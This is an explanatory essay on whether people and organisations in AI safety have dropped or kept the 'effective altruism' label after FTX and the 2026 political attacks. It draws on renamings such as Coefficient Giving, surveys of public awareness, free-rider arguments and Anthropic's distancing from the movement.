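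None of these reasons concerned the label. 80,000 Hours answered "No — not at all" to the question of whether its values had changed, and listed impartiality among the values it had taken from effective altruism. Its argument for concentrating on AI was also an effective altruist one, because it claimed to have compared causes and found that its staff could do the most good there. Jess Binksmith, replying to readers on the forum, added that an explicit focus on AGI would make the organisation more transparent about what it thought most pressing, which is close to Zabel's point about honesty.

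The shift also reduced the help effective altruism got from one of its main sources of recruits, though perhaps not by much. Arden Koehler, who runs 80,000 Hours' website, had dropped a plan to update its article on building the movement. She guessed that the organisation would bring in slightly fewer new members than it otherwise would have. But it would keep linking to the EA Forum and advertising the movement's conferences, and growing effective altruism had never been one of its targets in her five years there.

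Some student organisers founded separate AI safety groups, while others renamed the groups they had. The number of AI safety groups at universities grew from almost none to about 70 within a few years, and many of them split off from effective altruism groups. Their organisers hoped to reach students who would never come to a discussion about how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy, which had funded both kinds of group, handed the effective altruism groups over to CEA and most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, an organisation that supports people entering the field. It said that it generally wanted to move its small grants elsewhere and that Kairos had a strong team. It did not say that it wanted to keep the two kinds of group apart, though giving them different funders will tend to do so.

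Effective Altruism Cambridge became Meridian. Its invitation to new workspace members mentioned the old name in brackets and didn't explain the change. The new name did little to hide the group's ties to effective altruism, since the invitation was addressed to "EAs and impact-focused people" and thanked Open Philanthropy for paying for membership. Meridian had a large AI safety community but was also planning a reading group on global health, so it hadn't turned into an AI safety group.

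A student group that renamed itself PISE, with the P and I standing for "positive impact", published its reasons. Some members had found the group by searching for phrases about making the world a better place, and the organisers thought these people would not have found it under the old name, because fewer people know the word "altruism". They also worried about how an "-ism" sounds. PISE was more popular than "EA" among friends they asked before the change, but most of the people who stayed in the group preferred "EA" or didn't mind. A survey researcher warned against reading much into that, because anyone who has spent time around effective altruism is likely to come to like the name. The group's experience doesn't show whether a friendlier name brings in people who stay.

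### Why Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving

None of Open Philanthropy's published reasons for changing its name concerned effective altruism, though some people saw the change as another attempt to escape the label. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that the organisation had worked mainly for one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and now wanted to advise many donors. It adds that people confused the organisation with better-known ones, and that "Open" had referred partly to an unusual degree of transparency, such as publishing notes of nearly every conversation with an expert, which the organisation had given up as it grew.

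Coefficient Giving's leaders have consistently linked its new name to its work with other donors. In the announcement of 18 November 2025, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called that work "a key reason" for the decision to change the name. Tuna told Stanford's centre on philanthropy, in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, that the name marked a new start as an "explicitly multidonor organization". Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Tuna and her husband in 2025, up from just over $100 million the year before.

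In *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, posted on the EA Forum, Gertler (2025) answered "Nope" to the question of whether the organisation's relationship with effective altruism had changed. It would still fund CEA and other groups that helped the community grow. He also confirmed that the confusion with OpenAI was real, since journalists had come to meetings believing Open Philanthropy was part of it. The old name didn't mention effective altruism either, so changing it could not remove the effective altruist label.

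When a reporter asked Berger about the label ten months later, he said that it has "a lot of baggage" and has taken many blows to its reputation (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He still considered the movement's goal of using reason and evidence to help others "pretty core" to the organisation's work, and he pointed out that many of the organisation's staff came from outside the movement. A funder looking for new donors has an obvious interest in avoiding baggage, which may have made a new name more attractive, though nobody at Coefficient Giving has said so.

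### "We'll take it from here"

In *The soul of EA is in trouble*, published in May 2025, Reardon accepted much of the argument for separation and agreed that labels can make alliances harder. But he worried that people who stop asking what does the most good may end up pursuing influence for its own sake. He described them as thinking that effective altruism had shown them the right problem and that they would "take it from here".

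Reardon illustrated this with a partly fictionalised retreat held by a local group that had given itself a neutral name. Only three or four of the 25 people were vegetarian or vegan, where he would once have expected about 70%. At a talk on earning to give, people asked questions he would expect from strangers, such as whether charities work at all. Vegetarianism isn't a test of whether someone understands AI, but Reardon thought effective altruists should be able to look at factory farming and explain why their own project matters more. Explaining this forces them to say how their work on AI would prevent a disaster.

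His better example was a course run by BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety. The course's most accessible reading on AI's dangers covered discrimination, copyright, working conditions and faulty self-driving cars before anything he considered a serious risk. He had met several graduates who seemed unaware that anyone worried about extinction. He wrote that organisations were making similar compromises to gain credibility and planned to use their influence later, when there were clearer ways to reduce the risk. He compared them to a young idealist in politics who compromises for years and ends up voting for things out of loyalty to the team.

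This is a serious objection to some ways of separating AI safety from effective altruism, but not to Zabel's. She wanted recruiters to start by saying that everyone might die, which is blunter than anything in an introductory course on effective altruism. Reardon's evidence concerns groups that leave out the movement's name and also talk about extinction less openly than before.

A commenter on his essay distinguished three ways in which people might drift:

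- They keep their original aim but never act on it. They plan to gain influence first and use it to reduce existential risk afterwards, but there is always more influence to gain and they can never be sure that the critical moment has come, so they miss it.
- Their values change a little at a time. The commenter took this from a story by Scott Alexander in which someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to commit murder. He accepts, and is then slightly more willing to take the next pill. Someone in Washington may similarly begin to believe that beating China is what matters most. An organisation can change in the same way if it hires people for their connections and the staff who care most about extinction leave.
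- They go on seeking status, as most people do, but start to get it for different things. Among effective altruists a person could win respect by being frugal and working to reduce existential risk. In the wider world they win it by building better products or taking up whatever issue is in the news.

The commenter guessed that the last was the most common, and didn't think staying small was the answer. Reardon thought all three were happening and making one another worse. Neither had evidence of how often each occurs, and Reardon wrote that things had not yet reached a crisis.

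Two of these dangers apply just as much to someone who was never an effective altruist. Vanessa could wait too long to use her influence, or come to care more about prestige than about keeping her family alive. She couldn't lose the habit of comparing AI with other causes, because she never claimed to have it. Jelle Donders, replying to Zabel, thought this habit was the main thing the movement had to offer. An effective altruist will work on existential risk as long as it seems the best thing to do, but a person recruited only for existential risk has no particular reason to notice when it no longer is. Another commenter imagined effective altruists in the early 2010s skipping the principles and just telling people to give to good charities. They might have raised plenty of money but taken much longer to think about AI.

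Reardon had named 80,000 Hours as the clearest case of people who believed the analysis was finished. Koehler shared several of his worries but told him he was wrong about 80,000 Hours. She argued that every organisation has to aim at something more specific than "the good", and that 80,000 Hours had replaced one such aim, helping people change careers, with another. Its chief executive had recently spent several weeks on which problems within AI were most pressing, comparing misaligned systems with coups carried out using AI and with the welfare of digital minds. Koehler still planned for the website to teach readers to think impartially and about scale, even though this made the site more complicated and would drive some readers away. She feared that readers would otherwise take any job with "AI safety" in its title and have a career in "something something AI".

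## Did dropping the label help, and what did it cost?

Several of the reasons people gave for dropping the label imply that it turns listeners against people who use it, and that dropping it solves the problem. Even if the label does put listeners off, dropping it might not win them back.

### Who has heard of it

Most Americans have never heard of effective altruism, so they can't dislike it. After FTX's collapse, a YouGov poll of 1,000 people suggested that 22% were familiar with it. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* calls this very unlikely and cites an earlier survey of 6,130 people, in which 19% said they had heard of the movement but only 2.6% passed strict checks. The Nonlinear Library, which turns forum posts into audio, carries a similar result from October 2023, with no sign of a dramatic rise in awareness since May 2022, before FTX collapsed.

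The most detailed figures come from Pulse, a Rethink Priorities survey. About 5,600 American adults answered its second round between February and April 2025. The researchers estimated that 12% of adults would say they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a made-up term. The researchers therefore asked people who claimed to understand effective altruism to explain it. On a generous reading of the answers, 1–2% of adults knew what it was, and on a strict reading fewer than 1% did.

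Many more people, 16%, had heard of FTX, and 20% had heard of Bankman-Fried. Most of them couldn't have said what effective altruism was, which supports Reardon's view that outsiders hardly thought about it. Among the few who did know the movement by the strict test, those who had also heard of FTX rated effective altruism 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who hadn't. The gap is what we would expect if FTX had damaged the name, though people who follow business scandals may also differ in other ways.

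Among people who knew effective altruism, 65–70% felt positive about it and 20–28% felt negative. In *Pulse 2024*, the first round of the survey, those who met the strict standard for knowing it were 51% positive and 38% negative. The difference probably means little, because this group was only 1–2% of 5,600 people, or about 55 to 110 respondents.

In a survey of people who hadn't heard of the movement, 57% responded positively to a short description of it and 7% responded negatively. Among Democrats 67% were positive, compared with 50% of Republicans, whose opinion had also fallen more since 2024. The survey took place well over a year before the Pentagon's posts. Its description was favorable, focusing on evidence and cost-effective charities and mentioning AI only at the end. People who first heard of the movement in September 2026 probably got a different description.

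Newer figures are scarce. Singer (2026) wrote that October, in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, that most people familiar with the movement's tenets supported it. He cited The Economist but gave no percentage. His claim agrees with the Pulse results, but people who know a movement's tenets have often sought them out. People who know only the movement's name, and that the president's allies hate it, may view it quite differently.

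### What the name does to a message about AI

An AI safety advocate needs to know whether people take a warning about AI less seriously when it comes with the movement's name. Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, which would show half the participants a message from an AI safety group and the other half the same message from a group "linked to effective altruism". The closest evidence comes from pilot studies in which Rethink Priorities compared reactions to names and descriptions.

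In one study, researchers randomly split about 2,100 American adults into three groups. One group rated bare names, such as "effective altruism" and "longtermism", on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". Another rated descriptions without the names, and the third saw both together. People rated nearly everything more positively when they saw a description, with or without the name. The exception was longtermism, which did badly in every form. Most bare names scored lower mainly because more people gave a neutral answer, presumably because they didn't know what the words meant. The American public seems to have been unfamiliar with the term "effective altruism" more than hostile to it.

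In another pilot, about 1,200 British adults rated several ideas and causes, each with a description. AI safety was among the best liked, averaging 6.00 out of 7. Effective altruism scored slightly lower, about the same as "effective giving", which averaged 5.65. The researchers estimated that 61% of people would rate AI safety above effective giving (50% would mean no difference) and about 78% would rate it above longtermism. An AI safety group therefore probably gains a little by calling itself an AI safety group, and rather more by not mentioning longtermism.

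But every participant in the British study rated every item, which encourages people to compare them. One of the researchers explained in the comments that this design is a poor way to estimate how many supporters a group would gain or lose because of its name when people see that group alone. The samples were also too small to detect modest differences.

Intuition is a poor substitute for this kind of research. Rethink Priorities opened prediction markets on six of its results, and the bettors got four wrong. For example, they expected British people to prefer "effective altruism" to "global catastrophic risk reduction", but the reverse was true.

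AI safety polls well without any movement attached to it. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, in which 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. The institute is an advocacy group, but focus groups that summer had similar results. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an argument for safety rules that worked with conservative and liberal men and women. It starts with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves on to the July break-in at Hugging Face, and ends with future catastrophes. A campaigner can make that argument without mentioning effective altruism, so even a small penalty for mentioning it would be a reason to leave it out.

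### The people who do know the name

Lobbyists care less about national averages than about a few hundred officials, donors and journalists. The Pulse survey didn't sample those groups separately, but it found that awareness of effective altruism was higher among men, people aged 25 to 45, people with high incomes and graduates of elite universities. People like these are common in AI companies and congressional offices.

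Forum writers disagree about how well people in technology know the name. One guessed in 2025 that perhaps 20% recognised it, and that those who did gave it very little thought. Another thought that people who work on AI in Silicon Valley were a fair bit more likely to recognise it, and that many of them disliked it. A third compared effective altruism to NASCAR, which he knew about but didn't have much of an opinion on. These were all guesses made before the 2026 attacks.

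Some specialists disliked the movement years before FTX failed. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, recalls a colleague at a Cambridge centre for existential risk research saying in 2019 that effective altruism "is the devil". Torres, now a fierce critic of the movement, strongly disagreed at the time.

Better evidence of harm comes from people who experienced it. A full-time organiser for effective altruism in Switzerland wrote in 2024 that people had several times refused to speak at events, or even advertise them, because of how it might look. This happened most often in the policy world, and one person would have happily taken part if the event had used a different name. The organiser had also once missed out on a job partly because of the affiliation. In the same discussion, a retired member of the armed forces said that it was generally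 a bad idea to admit to effective altruism in defence circles, and that it had seemed just as unwise to mention military service among effective altruists.

These are a few people's experiences, but they fit the surveys. Someone who uses the name can lose a speaker or a job if the listener already has an opinion of it, but most of the public had no opinion.

### Whether distance protected anyone

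Anthropic is the most awkward case for anyone who recommends distance from effective altruism. Its president told Wired in March 2025 that she didn't identify with the term, but eleven months later the defence secretary accused the company of hiding behind effective altruism. In September 2026 Torres still called Anthropic "basically an EA organization", because Dario Amodei had been one of the first effective altruists. An AFP article that eNCA published in November reported that Amodei now distances himself from the movement, but also mentioned his sister's marriage to Karnofsky. Journalists and critics were linking Anthropic to the movement through its founders' history and family, which dropping the label couldn't change.

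The attacks might have been worse if Anthropic's founders had called themselves effective altruists on television. Hegseth could have quoted them, and other Republicans would have had less reason to doubt him. Nobody can rule this out, because nobody can test what would have happened if Anthropic had kept the label. But the dispute with the Pentagon was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a franker answer to a magazine a year earlier would have done little to change that. Denying the label also gave critics something else to mock.

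Anthropic may be a misleading example, though, because its founders are famous and their connections are easy to look up. Distancing oneself from effective altruism could work much better for a junior researcher who once went to a conference and received a small grant. Such successes would go unnoticed, because reporters don't write about a congressional aide whom nobody attacked. One speaker would have accepted the Swiss invitation had it come under another name, which is a small piece of evidence that changing the label can change what people do.

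### What a vague answer costs

Dropping the label can damage trust, depending on how people answer when asked about their connection to effective altruism. The forum member who began the argument over the Wired article said the answers had made them trust Anthropic less to be honest later, when the stakes would be higher. That is a serious problem for an AI safety company, because outsiders often have to take its word for what its models did in testing. If it is vague about something anyone can look up, they will wonder about the things they can't check. Another participant thought people who had stopped being effective altruists should at least admit they used to be, and preferably explain what had changed.

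The Swiss organiser described an AI governance organisation, funded by Open Philanthropy, that had always been open about its money and its founders' ties to the movement. The organiser expected the OpenAI board crisis to have hurt the organisation's reputation. Instead, its leaders said, contacts outside the movement came to them for help in understanding the crisis and had no trouble telling them apart from Altman or Bankman-Fried. The organiser guessed that the leaders had earned this trust by being open about something unpopular. This is one unnamed organisation's account of itself, but it suggests that an open connection to the movement needn't be ruinous.

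People can also avoid the label without being evasive. One forum member prefers to say that effective altruism has influenced them, and describes feminism and consequentialism the same way. They think the movement's ideas spread best without a brand, because a brand is easy to attack and makes listeners decide whether the speaker is on their side. A development economist in the same discussion happily uses the label with other economists, who take it to mean an interest in cost-effectiveness. The label would mislead people in the Bay Area, who would take it to mean that the economist believes AI is very dangerous.

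The organiser suggested explaining what one means by the word and letting people learn over time. Someone replied that there isn't time for that in a cover letter or on a first date. This seems right, and it is a good reason to leave the word out at first, but a much worse reason to claim to know little about the movement when a reporter asks.

### Leaving the name to others

The organiser mainly complained about free riders, people who benefit from the movement but leave others to defend it in public. The organiser compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and they all end up worse off. Suppose a hundred people share the label, and each person who drops it avoids ten units of embarrassment but makes the name one unit worse for each of the other ninety-nine. Any one of them gains by leaving, but if they all leave, each avoids ten units and suffers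 ninety-nine.

Dropping the label is a dilemma for the people who leave only if being associated with it can still hurt them afterwards. If people no longer associate them with it, their leaving harms only those who stayed. Anthropic's experience suggests that well-known people often remain associated with the label, so they have an interest in its reputation whether or not they use it.

The organiser also explained why the name's reputation gets worse as people stop using it. After a scandal, people look for everyone connected to the culprit. Nobody does this after a success, so unless the people behind it mention effective altruism, the public mostly hears about the movement when something has gone wrong. The few who still use the name become "tokens", a term the organiser took from Rosabeth Moss Kanter's research on companies with very few women, where male colleagues treated each woman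 as a representative of all women. If only three people in an office admit to being effective altruists, everyone else will judge the movement by those three.

Olvera (2026), who joined the effective altruism movement while working as a diplomat in West Africa, wrote in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that much of the movement wasn't speaking up while the Trump administration and the press singled it out. She thinks people now judge it by a loud minority who believe AI is more likely than not to kill everyone, and don't hear about its work on malaria nets or lead paint. Most of the AI safety people she knows work on practical matters such as computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls, and many would rather avoid even the name "AI safety".

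Olvera describes her own circle, and she doesn't count who kept quiet. She also explains some of the silence innocently, since many people now join AI safety because they care about AI, so they never had the label and have no duty to defend it. She suspects that many of the gloomiest advocates exaggerate the danger to spur people to act, which is a serious accusation to base on private conversations.

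The free-rider argument has had good replies. One commenter imagined a member, Jane, who hides her connection to effective altruism because prominent effective altruists have caused a scandal. The problem would disappear if Jane were braver or if the prominent people had behaved better, and the commenter didn't see why Jane should be the one to fix it. It is also hard to call someone a free rider if they give away 10% of their income or work for far less than they could earn elsewhere.

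Some people keep their distance because they object to other members. A commenter in the discussion of *EA adjacency as FTX trauma* wanted distance from the movement because of racism and sympathy for far-right views within it. For this commenter, as for Elmore, keeping the label would mean publicly supporting something they oppose.

These replies are convincing about blame, but the name's reputation can still get worse even if each person who leaves has a good reason. The commenter who invented Jane suggested naming factions, as churches and political parties do, so that members can belong to the whole and still make clear which part they reject. Effective altruism hasn't managed this. The development economist jokingly suggested "bed nets not light cone" (the light cone is all of space and time that our actions could affect), but an AI safety advocate would need a different slogan.

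### Who pays for the conferences

Effective altruism's conferences, local groups and online forum help AI safety organisations find staff and ideas. In the argument about Anthropic, one participant worried that donors and volunteers will underestimate how useful these shared institutions are, and support them too little, if the organisations that benefit never acknowledge the help.

Others answered that Anthropic had given plenty back, citing the founders' pledges, the large paper gains of early investors from the movement, and the amount of safety research the company publishes. The participant agreed that Anthropic had contributed something, but still thought the institutions were getting less support than they should. An Anthropic employee thought the movement had been good for the company on the whole, and agreed that it would be better to acknowledge this.

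Another commenter estimated in 2025 that people sympathetic to effective altruism might hold shares worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more. The commenter cared much more about how these people used that money than about how they described themselves. If the donations are large enough, they could outweigh any lack of public thanks. But money for AI research or malaria nets doesn't pay for a student group or a forum, and a donor who avoids the movement's name may be reluctant to fund an organisation that uses it.

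### People who kept the name

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, said in 2025 that he still identified as an effective altruist and was not "EA adjacent". He was "extremely against" embezzling billions of dollars, and thought FTX was a good reminder not to do evil things for overcomplicated altruistic reasons. But he believed in looking for the most effective ways to do good and acting on them, and thought Bankman-Fried's crimes had no bearing on that. He also respected many people in the movement and thought they did important work.

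His reasoning is sound for someone whose objection would have been to the fraud. It doesn't apply to people who reject impartiality, or to a lobbyist who agrees with all of it but still needs a Republican senator's vote. One person who replied hoped that a few more prominent members would informally say the same. Another, who had joined when the movement was about global poverty, said its focus on AI had ended their attachment to it, and that it had "gone from tuberculosis to transhumanism". An AI safety researcher who keeps the label may therefore encourage colleagues but also confirm to members like this one that the movement has changed.

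The Swiss organiser had hesitated to take a job that would put effective altruism on their CV permanently, because the movement might fall into disgrace. They took it because they knew their reasons and could explain them to anyone willing to listen. An investor or official who has already made up their mind may not be, but the organiser at least doesn't have to keep track of different accounts.

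CEA responded to the attacks of 2026 by talking more. It had already said in 2025 that it wanted to build up the movement's brand. Robinson told AFP that the movement should explain itself better. He added, "We're on an up right now", and pointed to attendance at its conference in New York that October, according to eNCA. Attendance is a reasonable measure of enthusiasm among people already interested in effective altruism, but not of whether the explanations are reaching anyone hostile to it.

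The conference also gave reporters other effective altruists to quote. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, said the movement's turn to AI had put him off a little at first, but that he had been "totally wrong about it". Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian nonprofit, called the movement "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement", so even some attendees were wary of calling themselves effective altruists.

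Effective altruism has no official spokesperson, and the Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought this was good, though it meant "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Without a spokesperson, any reply to officials who attack the movement also has to come from people still willing to use its name.
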